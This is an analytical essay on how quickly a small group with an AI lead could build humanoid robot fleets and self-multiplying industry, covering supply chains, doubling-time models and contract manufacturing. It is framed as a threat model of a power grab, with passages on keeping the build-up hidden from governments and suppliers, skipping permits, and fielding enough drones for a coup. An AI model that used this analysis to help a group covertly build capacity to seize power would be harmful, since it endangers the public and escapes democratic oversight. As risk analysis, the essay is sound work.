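The makers would be the first to notice. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped 74% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and the group would be ordering more than two and a half times as many as the two companies had made in total by late summer. Their other customers would notice when deliveries stopped. Market analysts count shipments every quarter, and Unitree, which is listed in Shanghai, publishes its revenue. The Chinese government would probably also take an interest, since nearly all the robots would come from its territory and the order would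 cost at least as much as the $2 billion Morgan Stanley estimated for China's whole humanoid market in 2026.

If the group assembled the robots itself, it would still have to buy parts. It would need 600,000 planetary reducers and 400,000 cycloidal ones, in each case a fifth of the world's current annual output. If it wanted the complex hands described above, it would also need 5.6 million strain wave gears, nearly half of the world's output. Suppliers would notice orders of this size, whoever placed them.

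The fleet might also do less work than its size suggests. At half of human efficiency, 100,000 robots working one eight-hour shift a day would do the work of 50,000 people, and only in tasks that suit them. If they could work around the clock, they would do the work of 150,000, slightly more than the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. If each robot broke down once a month, the group would have to repair more than 3,000 a day. Until robots can repair each other, the repairs would require a large human staff who know what the fleet is doing.

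A group that already controls a robot maker doesn't have to order robots from anyone. Shipment figures may not include the robots that a maker keeps. Morgan Stanley's forecast, for example, leaves out those made for internal use. The group would still depend on outside suppliers for any parts it could not make itself, and its own workers would see the robots leave the line. Making 100,000 humanoids would take nearly two years at 1,000 a week, the rate Tesla hopes to exceed by the end of 2026, or five weeks at 20,000 a week.

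## How much of the delay AI can remove

The factory times and robot forecasts above assume ordinary engineers and managers. A group with an AI lead would have much better ones, so it should beat those figures. By how much depends on what takes up the time. Part of any lead time goes on thinking: designing the plant and the product, planning the work and choosing suppliers. Part goes on waiting for others, such as officials reviewing a permit or a manufacturer with a full order book. The rest is the physical work of construction, installation and testing. AI speeds up the thinking directly. It can shorten the waiting and the physical work only by changing what the group has to wait for or build, or by making the builders more productive.

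### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the steps follow one another, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here 1 − p is the part that takes as long as before, and p/s is the time the accelerated part now takes. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with many processors.

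Take an illustrative 24-month project with 6 months of design, 6 of permits and 12 of physical work. Design is a quarter of the total, so if AI makes it ten times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (0.75 + 0.25/10) = 1.29,

and the project takes 18.6 months. Instant design would bring it down only to 18. Once a group can design ten times faster than people, even far better AI would save it less than three weeks more, unless the AI also affects the other steps.

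Design may take an even smaller share of a real project. In the timeline above for a Western robot factory, finding land and designing the plant took 4 of 35 months. Doing both ten times faster would cut the total to 31.4 months, a speed-up of about 1.1 times.

Clever design can also remove work from later steps. A robot with fewer parts takes fewer machines to make, so there is less to install and qualify. It also needs fewer parts from suppliers. If each humanoid used half as many reducers, today's reducer output would be enough for a million humanoids a year instead of 500,000. The next table assumes that a simpler product cuts the physical work by a quarter and that building around the clock then doubles the pace of that work. Each row adds a change to the row above.

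| Change | Design | Permits | Physical work | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.6 | 6 | 12 | 18.6 | 1.3 |
| Simpler product | 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 15.6 | 1.5 |
| Building around the clock | 0.6 | 6 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| A site that needs no new permits | 0.6 | 0 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Running three shifts instead of one triples the working hours, but it seems safer to assume that the pace only doubles, because concrete still has to cure and deliveries still have to arrive. The extra shifts also need extra workers, and a human manager could order those shifts without help from AI.

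The change in the final row cuts the remaining time by more than half. As long as permits take six months, no improvement in design or construction can make the project more than four times faster. The group gains most from AI if it finds a way to skip the permits, which depends more on judgement than on speed.

### How much faster engineering gets

A tenfold speed-up in design is already plausible for some products. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (*Design Conductor*, 2026) gave an AI agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor. Within 12 hours it had produced several complete layouts, the files a factory uses to make a chip. The agent wrote its own tests, compared the processor's behaviour with a reference simulator, traced each fault to its cause and revised the design. The design reached a clock rate of 1.48 gigahertz, against a target of 1.6.

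A leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months and hundreds of engineers to design, but it is far harder to design than the agent's processor, which performs roughly like an Intel Celeron from 2011. Verkor, the startup behind the agent, also has an interest in a good result. Chip design suits AI unusually well because nearly all of it happens in software and a simulator can check exactly whether the design works. But the simulations can be slow, and somebody still has to manufacture the chip.

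The gains look smaller where AI helps a person instead of doing the whole job. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Each attempted three digital design tasks, with or without an AI tool that builds prototypes from written requests. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time, and product managers gained more than designers. All four researchers work for Figma, which makes the tool. A 20% saving would cut the design stage of the 24-month project from 6 months to 4.8, making the whole project 1.05 times as fast.

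Within a year, AI has gone from modestly helping people program robots to doing nearly all of the programming itself. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude, the company's AI model, took about half as long as the other. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do most of the tasks without human help. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, it took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without.

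The human times come from only two small teams of beginners, so the ratio of nearly 19 to 1 does not show how AI compares with professional engineers. The model also failed at the last task. It could get the robot behind the ball, but its program could not control the robot precisely enough to knock the ball home. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that hardware is not what holds back robotic automation, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. The fragile hands on Tesla's robots suggest that this is only partly true of humanoids.

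### AI-directed human labour

Before robots can do most manual work, AI could make human workers more productive by directing them. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones. An AI system watches each job, advises the worker in real time, improves methods across the factory and coordinates large crews. None of this requires better robots, so they expect it to come before factories without workers.

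They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. The factors below multiply to 12, which they round to 10.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs |

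Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. The estimate is also for a whole economy's output, while a small group would care about the speed of particular projects.

**More productive workers.** The twofold factor assumes that AI can bring most workers close to the level of the best. The gap comes partly from knowledge, which AI can supply through an earpiece, and partly from dexterity, stamina or motivation, which are much harder to pass on.

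*Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that research on AI at work has mostly looked at desk jobs, so there is little evidence on manual work. The most encouraging result comes from *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), in which nine people tried a wearable assistant on assembly tasks. Their average time fell from 542 seconds to 219, a speedup of about 2.5 times, and the assistant prevented critical errors. But the sample is very small, and someone who had done the same job for years would probably gain less.

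A much larger trial found a smaller benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work and let about half of them use leading AI models. Access to AI did not significantly raise the share who completed the work, though those who had it tended to get further. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with no benefit and with a large one. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

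The beginners had to ask for help and upload their own photos, whereas Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a system that watches all the time. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. But constant watching only helps if the system notices mistakes. *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of real-time assistants, describes a user who asked a model called DuplexOmni to watch the assembly of a toy vehicle and point out errors. The user fitted the excavator arm backwards, and the model did not point out the mistake. One miss by one model is weak evidence about the best systems, but this kind of failure would matter on a production line.

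**Better-run firms.** The threefold factor is the largest and probably the hardest to achieve. Better advice would close the gap between average and top firms only to the extent that better decisions cause it. Top firms may also have newer machines, better locations or more reliable suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by assuming that AI raises a firm's productivity by two standard deviations rather than three, because it would improve things like equipment quality more slowly.

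Experience with earlier AI suggests that adopting it can lower factories' productivity before raising it. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were slightly less productive at first, by 1.33 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the AI index. Plants that expect large gains adopt AI sooner, and correcting for this raised the estimated loss to about 60 points. That estimate applies to plants whose adoption depended on whether they had people with AI skills, and it is so large that it is probably a poor guide to the typical factory.

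The loss seems to have come partly from trouble coordinating production steps, because half-finished goods piled up. Older firms also cut back on basic practices such as tracking output against targets, which explained about a third of their losses. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over the following four years. The AI they used was far weaker than today's, but a modern system would still have to change how the plant works before its advice made much difference.

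More recent evidence points to productivity gains that come through experience. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* links investment in AI to productivity growth in recent years, though not over the decade before. It attributes this growth to lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm, which the firm builds up by doing the work. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya access to AI assistance and found that the gains differed from one business to another.

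**More manual workers.** The last factor depends on office workers across the economy changing jobs. A small group can't cause this, although it could use its wealth to hire people away from other employers. The additional workers would also need machines and places to work. Adding a night shift to a plant that now closes in the evening might nearly double its output, but many steel and chemical plants already run day and night.

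Without this factor, the estimate falls from about ten to six. In a footnote, *The Industrial Explosion* calls a sixfold gain aggressive for estimating how quickly physical capital could double, because building new factories quickly is difficult, and suggests a factor of 2 to 4 instead. If the same factor applied to the 12 months of physical work in the 24-month project, they would shrink to between 3 and 6. With design ten times faster as well, the whole project would take between 9.6 and 12.6 months, and permits would take up about half of that time or more.

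With these savings, a government that expected two years' warning might get less than one. But every worker who wears a camera and takes instructions from the system also sees what the group is building, so speeding up this way gives up the secrecy that machines without human staff would provide.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of what makes a factory work is *tacit knowledge*, the skill and experience that people have never put into words. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, raised this as an objection in the Asterisk conversation with Ajeya Cotra. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks, he argued, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. They would lack what thousands of specialists in Taiwan know, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing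 a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems to do these jobs, because automating them is profitable. Even where they haven't, Cotra argues, a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the profit motive is as strong as Cotra thinks. Chip plants have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, so replacing the remaining staff might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that being able to build new plants would be worth more, since demand for AI chips is outrunning supply. Lee agrees that new plants would be profitable. But if the shortage is of expertise that Taiwanese engineers can't easily teach Americans, that expertise may be just as hard to teach a machine.

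Both of Cotra's replies are weaker for a small group in a hurry than for the AI industry over ten years, the period Cotra has in mind. Training on tacit knowledge requires data from inside the factories, which belongs to the manufacturers. An AI company could have the best models and still know little about how a reducer maker grinds its gears. Trial and error would avoid the need for this data, but each trial occupies a machine and uses up material, so gaining the knowledge would still depend on physical work.

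Lee's example is also more extreme than anything the group would face. The specialists still exist, so the group can hire some of them or buy the firm that employs them. It also doesn't need to run the whole chip industry, only to make robots or whatever else it wants, and robot parts need far less precision than chips. A lack of tacit knowledge would therefore slow the group most if it tried to do without experienced people, for example to keep its plans secret.

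Lee thinks that if people were willing, an AI system could run a whole society by directing them through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything humans do. Lee hopes people would refuse to live that way. Cotra finds it plausible that the AI would need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots, while Lee expects it would need far more, because mines, power lines and cables all need somebody on the spot.

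### Experiments and organisations

Some questions can only be settled by experiment. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that certain kinds of technological progress may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for running experiments. For example, testing whether a new robot hand will last for 2,000 hours of work takes 83 days, even if the hand runs without a break. Testing a hundred hands at once gives better statistics but takes just as long. Engineers can shorten such tests by overloading the parts, and better AI might predict wear from a simulation, but they would need to check the simulation against real hands before trusting it.

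The group could also skip some of the testing and accept more breakdowns. A company selling robots to the public would damage its reputation that way, but a group that needed a fleet to work for only a few weeks might not care. Such a group may therefore need less development time than a commercial company does.

A different objection is that organisations limit the pace of change more than technology does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, while the companies around them struggle with infighting and coordination. These are impressions, not measurements,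 but they fit what McElheran and colleagues found in older factories.

The objection is stronger for society as a whole than for a small group. A few people who agree on a goal and start a new company have no old departments to fight with, and McElheran and colleagues found that young firms with plans to grow gained more from AI. Mollick's productive teams are about the size of this group. But a new company has no factory, and if it buys an old one to save time, it takes on an organisation whose habits may be slow to change. The company also still has to deal with outside organisations, such as the electricity company and the permit office, that work at their own pace.

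Kapoor and colleagues treat such limits as open to change. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They think the next step is to ask whether the trials could be made faster too, for instance by running some tests on computers. The same question applies to factories, and xAI's shortcuts in Memphis are already part of the answer. Human managers found those shortcuts without superhuman AI, so any rich company willing to take legal risks can already save some of the time that a group with an AI lead could save.

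## How fast automated industry could multiply itself

Better design and AI-directed crews speed up each project, but the group still has to build its factories one after another. Growth could be much faster if robots did all the physical work of industry, including making more robots. One factory could then help build a second, and those two could build two more. *The Industrial Explosion* takes its title from this feedback loop. An *industrial explosion* is the accelerating growth in physical production that begins once automated factories and robots can make more of themselves. A whole set of factories can do this together, with some machines making parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself.

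The economy can't multiply itself quickly today because nobody can manufacture workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, explains in an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers that extra factories are useless without people to staff them. People therefore consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could produce their own labour, far more of their output could go into growth.

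Estimates of this growth usually give a doubling time, either for the stock of robots or for the economy's yearly output. The two are equal when everything grows at the same steady rate, but they can be very different at the start, when there are few robots in a large economy.

### Forethought's two estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, the stock of robots could at first double faster than it has in the past. The world's stock of robots most recently took 6 years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every 2 years.

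Their preferred method compares what factories are worth with what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to generate $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of their output minus the materials and services they bought. If all of this value took the form of new factories and machines, replacing the original capital would take

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years.

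(The research note prints both figures in billions, but it must mean trillions. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses data from the same source, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and puts all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion. The slip does not affect the ratio.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the result. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and wages are very roughly half the cost of new capital. But automated factories could run day and night, which they think would more than offset the labour costs, and AI management could cut the time by a further factor of 2 to 4. They estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

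The division slightly overstates the doubling time, because new machines could start work before the total had doubled. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is 2.1 × ln 2, or about 1.4 years, before any adjustments. More seriously, the division includes only the capital inside manufacturing. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from industries with their own capital, and those industries would have to double too.

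Their other method asks how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot can work three shifts a day, and they assume that AI makes it twice as productive as the average worker, so its work is worth 40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or 5 months.

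Davidson and Hadshar consider this too fast, partly because the $100,000 covers only a small share of what a factory costs. Manufacturers might spread that cost over 10 years of production. But if the stock of robots is to double in a year, somebody has to build new factories and recover their cost within that year, which makes this part of the price ten times higher. Suppose, for illustration, that $30,000 of the $100,000 goes towards the factory. The doubling time T, in years, then satisfies

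70,000 + 30,000 × 10/T = 240,000 × T,

which gives T = 1.3. If the whole $100,000 went towards the factory, T would be about 2.

Building faster also costs more. For the stock to double in 5 months, factories that now take a year or two to build would have to open within weeks, which probably requires new technology. With both corrections, Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at 1 to 2 years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers who may account for half the cost of making a robot.

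They rightly put less weight on this method, since the result depends heavily on how well the robots work. UBTECH reports that its robots are half as efficient as humans. At that level, a robot's work would be worth $60,000 a year, and it would take 20 months to earn back $100,000, even without the correction for new factories. The note's final estimate is more cautious than either calculation, with initial doubling times "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades".

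### The fastest an economy can grow

Binder uses input-output analysis, which tracks what each industry needs from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. The projection was right to within a couple of percentage points.

Binder starts with US government tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries bought from the others to make a dollar's worth of output. Binder adds the equipment and buildings that each industry needs and how fast they wear out, then replaces all the workers with robots and computers. Binder also assumes that people consume nothing, so everything left over after running costs and repairs becomes new capital, and finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum growth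 rate.

An invented economy with only two industries shows the idea. One industry makes steel, and the other turns steel into machines, including robots.

- Each $1 of machines contains $0.50 of steel.
- Making $1 of steel a year takes $2 of machines.
- Making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of machines.

Suppose the economy has $100 of machines, half in steelworks and half in machine factories. The steelworks make $25 of steel a year, and the machine factories use all of it to make $50 of machines. The economy therefore adds $50 of machines to its original $100, a growth rate of 50% a year.

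Any other split is slower. With $80 of machines in steel and $20 in machine-making, steel piles up while the factories make only $20 of machines a year. With the split reversed, the steelworks make $10 of steel, which is again enough for only $20 of machines. The maximum growth rate is

g = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5 per year.

The denominator is the $2 stock of machines needed to make $1 of machines a year, with $1 in the machine factories and $1 in the steelworks that supply them.

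If new machines start work at once, the stock doubles every ln 2 / 0.5 = 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth falls from 50% to 40% a year and doubling takes 1.7 years. If people also consume half of the output left after replacing worn-out machines, growth falls to 20% and doubling takes 3.5 years.

Construction delays slow growth further. If each new machine starts work T years after it is made, and r is the growth rate without any delay, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the actual rate g as the solution of

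g = r × e^(−gT).

In the two-industry economy without wear, a one-year wait for buildings raises the doubling time from 1.4 years to 2.0. If the machines were twice as productive, the same wait would raise it from 0.7 years to 1.2. The delay lengthens the doubling time by a larger proportion when the economy could otherwise grow faster.

The next table gives results for the real American data from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with plants running around the clock except for necessary maintenance. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

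| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers do the work, at a cost | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes 1 month to come into use, structures 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The AI Frontiers article summarises these results as a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays. If people consume half of the output, the doubling time is 20 months, apparently without the delays. Data from other rich countries give similar growth rates. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

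Binder also writes there that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without significantly affecting growth. The tables in the series suggest a larger effect. At today's operating hours, multiplying the cost by ten raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

Growth could be faster than these figures suggest, because they assume that factories keep their present methods, which suit expensive human labour. The third part of Binder's series estimates doubling times of four to eight months if industry dropped offices and other things that only people need, built cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and used more labour and less machinery. American industry worked more like this in 1947, when, by Binder's calculation, its maximum growth rate was more than twice what it is now. The size of some of these gains is very uncertain, but the changes seem likely to speed up growth.

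### Why the first doubling is slower

A real economy starts with the wrong mix of industries for growing at the maximum rate, much like the invented economy with too many machines making steel. Machinery accounts for 1.1% of American output, but would account for about 17% in an economy growing at that rate. Construction would have to rise from about 5% to about 20%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change, starting from an economy in which robots can already do everything. Binder uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size. Without construction delays, and with consumption held at today's level, energy production takes 4.3 years to double at current operating hours, or 2.4 years if plants run around the clock. If plants run around the clock but there is a half-year construction delay and people consume half of the output, the first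 doubling again takes 4.3 years, and the second takes another 2.3 years.

The number of robots grows much faster than the economy because there are so few at the start. In the model, it passes 20 million around the fourth year. Converting existing buildings and equipment speeds up the transition by a few months at most, because people still need most of them and much of the rest is housing.

Computer chips might be a tighter limit than the model allows. In the comments on the first part, a reader argued that doubling advanced chip production every year may be very hard. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to hold back growth, but had not studied the matter in detail and acknowledged that the broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck. An AI company would already own or rent many chips, so a shortage would probably hurt it later than most.

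### Learning by doing

Manufacturers usually get better at making things, and make them more cheaply, as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves. The estimates are between 1 and 10 doublings for most industries and 3 for the economy as a whole. They expect between 1 and 5 for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, the same resources can produce twice as many, so the number of robots doubles in half the time.

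Suppose a group has 10,000 robots and wants 10 million. That is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings. At a constant doubling time of one year, it takes 10 years. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it takes

3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125 = 5.4 years.

The first three doublings take more than half of this time, although they produce only 70,000 of the robots. Starting with more robots therefore saves a lot of time.

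| Robots at the start | Doublings to reach 10 million | Years at a constant rate | Years with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The time needed depends heavily on how quickly costs fall with experience, which is uncertain. If costs halved each time the number of robots doubled, the group could go from 10,000 robots to 10 million in 2 years. If they halved only after every five doublings, that would take 7.5 years. Costs can't keep falling this way forever. If they kept halving every three doublings, the group could build any number of robots within 6 years, which is physically impossible.

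A small group might learn more slowly than this rule suggests, because other companies have already found the easy improvements. By the end of 2026 the world will have made perhaps 70,000 humanoids. A group that made another 70,000 would double the industry's total experience only once, even though its own stock had doubled three times. At the rate for the economy as a whole, costs would fall by about a fifth instead of half. Better AI might make up the difference by learning more from each robot.

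### Could a small group grow this fast?

In theory, even a modest investment could start the loop. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of American output into an automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, roughly the share the country now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1%.

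American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so 0.1% is about $30 billion, only twice what Anthropic agreed to pay each year for computing at the Memphis sites. Taken literally, the model implies that one very rich company could build a machine economy as large as the rest of the US economy in about twelve years.

But the model lets the automated sector grow at the maximum rate from the first day, which would require mines, smelters, power stations, chip plants and machine-tool factories in the right proportions. A national economy has all of these, but a company with a few factories has to buy most of what it needs from outside. It can't, for example, build a chip plant at a hundredth of the usual size to match its own needs.

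At first, a small group may be able to grow faster than any of these estimates, because it can buy machines that others have already made instead of waiting for an economy to reproduce itself. Computing capacity at Colossus 2 doubled in under six months and then almost doubled again in ten weeks, because xAI could order chips and rent turbines from existing suppliers. A group with enough money could probably double a small robot fleet just as quickly.

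The group runs into trouble when its orders are large compared with what suppliers can make. In the example above, the last doubling adds 5 million robots. If every doubling takes a year, the group would need parts for 5 million robots in that year, ten times what the world's current output of reducers would allow. With learning, the last doubling takes an eighth of a year, so the group would be building at a rate of 40 million robots a year, or 80 times today's limit. The faster result rests on the unstated assumption that all the suppliers learn and grow as fast as the group does.

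The group could start making its own reducers, but then it would need grinding machines, bearings and special steel. If it made those too, it would need the equipment that makes them. Each step would end its reliance on one supplier but require another factory, which takes time to build. A group that went far enough would have built a small industrial economy and could expect to grow at roughly the rates Binder calculates, but only after a long period of much slower progress.

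If the group's lead means nobody else has AI good enough to run robots well, few rivals will compete for the parts, but suppliers will also have little reason to expand beyond what the group orders. If others do have such AI, suppliers will expand, but Binder expects investors to start outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the group would have to outbid those investors.

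The one-year doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how fast a single firm could grow. A rich group could grow faster than that for a while, but would then probably grow more slowly unless its suppliers were growing just as fast. The early growth might be enough for a coup, because a group that needs 10,000 drones doesn't need the industrial explosion it would take to outgrow the world economy.

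### Faster and slower forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, he described how superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months. A wealthy AI company would buy car factories or partner with their owners, then convert the factories to make robots, since cars and robots need similar parts. At first the company would pay millions of people to do the physical work, with AI coaching them through their phones. Robots would gradually take over this work and build more factories, mining equipment and machine tools.

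Kokotajlo thinks the physical scale-up will be a bigger bottleneck than teaching AI to control the robots. But 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots. If so, even a small share of that capacity would be enough.

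Converting car factories would solve only part of the problem, because they don't make the scarcest components. With the parts list used earlier, 100 million humanoids would need 100 to 200 times as many reducers as the world now makes. Refitting the factories alone could take most of a year at today's pace. Superintelligent AI might redesign the robots to avoid reducers, but a whole robot economy within months still seems too fast. A few converted plants could be working by then.

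The plan would also be hard for a small group to carry out alone. Kokotajlo places the workers in special economic zones and compares the effort to a wartime economy, both of which normally require a government.

Other forecasts range from months to decades. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman argues that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy itself, given how quickly complex animals reproduce. In an Epoch AI economic model described by 80,000 Hours, output grows by 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years, once a general-purpose robot costs less than $10,000. Many people with a background in economics expect a more gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years, and most economists doubt there will be any acceleration.

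Much of the disagreement is about whether robots will be able to do all the work. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu weigh three reasons to expect growth about ten times faster than today's against nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Binder accepts that full automation may never happen, but calls this a question of technology, not economics. Moorhouse interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and the person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum comments that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

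Robots still often fail at jobs much easier than many of those in a robot factory, but poor performance does not necessarily prevent growth. A robot that works at a tenth of the expected speed is much like one that costs ten times as much. In Binder's tables, that increase in cost roughly doubles the doubling time. Jobs that robots can't do at all are a bigger obstacle, because people have to do them.

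Binder answers that an economy could tolerate some of those jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good answer for a country, which already has the workers, but a small group would have to hire them. If its robots and staff together did the work of 150,000 people, it would need 7,500 employees to do one task in twenty.

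### Smaller machines

The most speculative way to avoid these limits is to make the machines much smaller, since many industrial processes run faster at a small scale. In a comment on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an engineer estimates that an automated machine shop one fifth of the normal size could copy itself in about five weeks. Its products would weigh 1/125 as much, but the small machines could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. The engineer notes that ovens and electric motors do not speed up in the same way, and calls the analysis crude.

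Davidson and Hadshar extend the idea to *nanotechnology*, by which they mean atomic-scale machines that could build a wide range of structures. Fast reproduction is physically possible, since some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. But none of these organisms can make steel or computer chips, so they are weak evidence of how soon anyone could build machines that reproduce as fast and also make what industry needs.

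Energy may limit how fast even very advanced machines can multiply. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works out how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to build another one. Binder finds that a system designed to last only a year could double in about ten days to a month, allowing for the factories and transport. Tiny machines would still need to store power overnight and carry it over long distances, so they would face much the same limit. But if they did all their work where they collected the sunlight, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

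Machines that could grow from sunlight and common materials would appeal to a small group more for independence from suppliers than for speed. The group could start from a laboratory and would not need reducer makers, car plants or a large workforce. But it would first have to invent the machines, partly through slow physical experiments. If it succeeded, the construction times and parts shortages of ordinary industry would offer very little protection against the group.

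## Renting or buying existing factories

Until somebody invents such machines, a group in a hurry has good reason to use existing factories. Much of the electronics industry works this way. According to Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to US investors, outside partners do the final assembly of almost all its hardware. The best known is Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer that assembles the iPhone and also makes AI servers for the chip designer Nvidia, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI and Taiwan's Foxconn to partner in AI hardware design and manufacturing* (2025).

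A group with a good robot design could hire a contract manufacturer to build it. The group would not have to find land, wait for building permits, build a plant or recruit thousands of workers. It would still have to find a manufacturer with enough spare capacity and adapt the design so that the manufacturer's workers could build the robot by the thousand.

### From design files to volume output

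The customer starts with a working prototype and design files, including drawings of every part, circuit layouts and a parts list. It sends these to several manufacturers, compares their bids and signs a contract with one. The manufacturer's engineers then review the design and suggest changes that make it easier to build, such as replacing six screws with a clip.

Once both sides agree on the design, toolmakers make the *tooling*, meaning the moulds, jigs and test rigs that fit only this product. The manufacturer makes a few trial batches and fixes any problems. Qualification comes next, then output rises as workers get faster and fewer units fail. The durations below are rough assumptions for a fairly simple robot, and a complicated product can take much longer.

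| Step | Months | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a manufacturer and sign a contract | 3 | 3 |
| Review the design | 2 | 5 |
| Make the tooling | 3 | 8 |
| Make trial batches | 3 | 11 |
| Qualify the line | 2 | 13 |
| Ramp up to full output | 5 | 18 |

On these assumptions, the line is ready after 13 months, compared with 35 months for the new Western factory in the earlier example and 14 for the converted car plant. Renting therefore saves nearly two years over building, but only one month over refitting a closed plant. AI would help most with the first two steps. If it cut them from five months to one, the line would be ready after 9 months, and most of the remaining time would be spent making and testing physical things.

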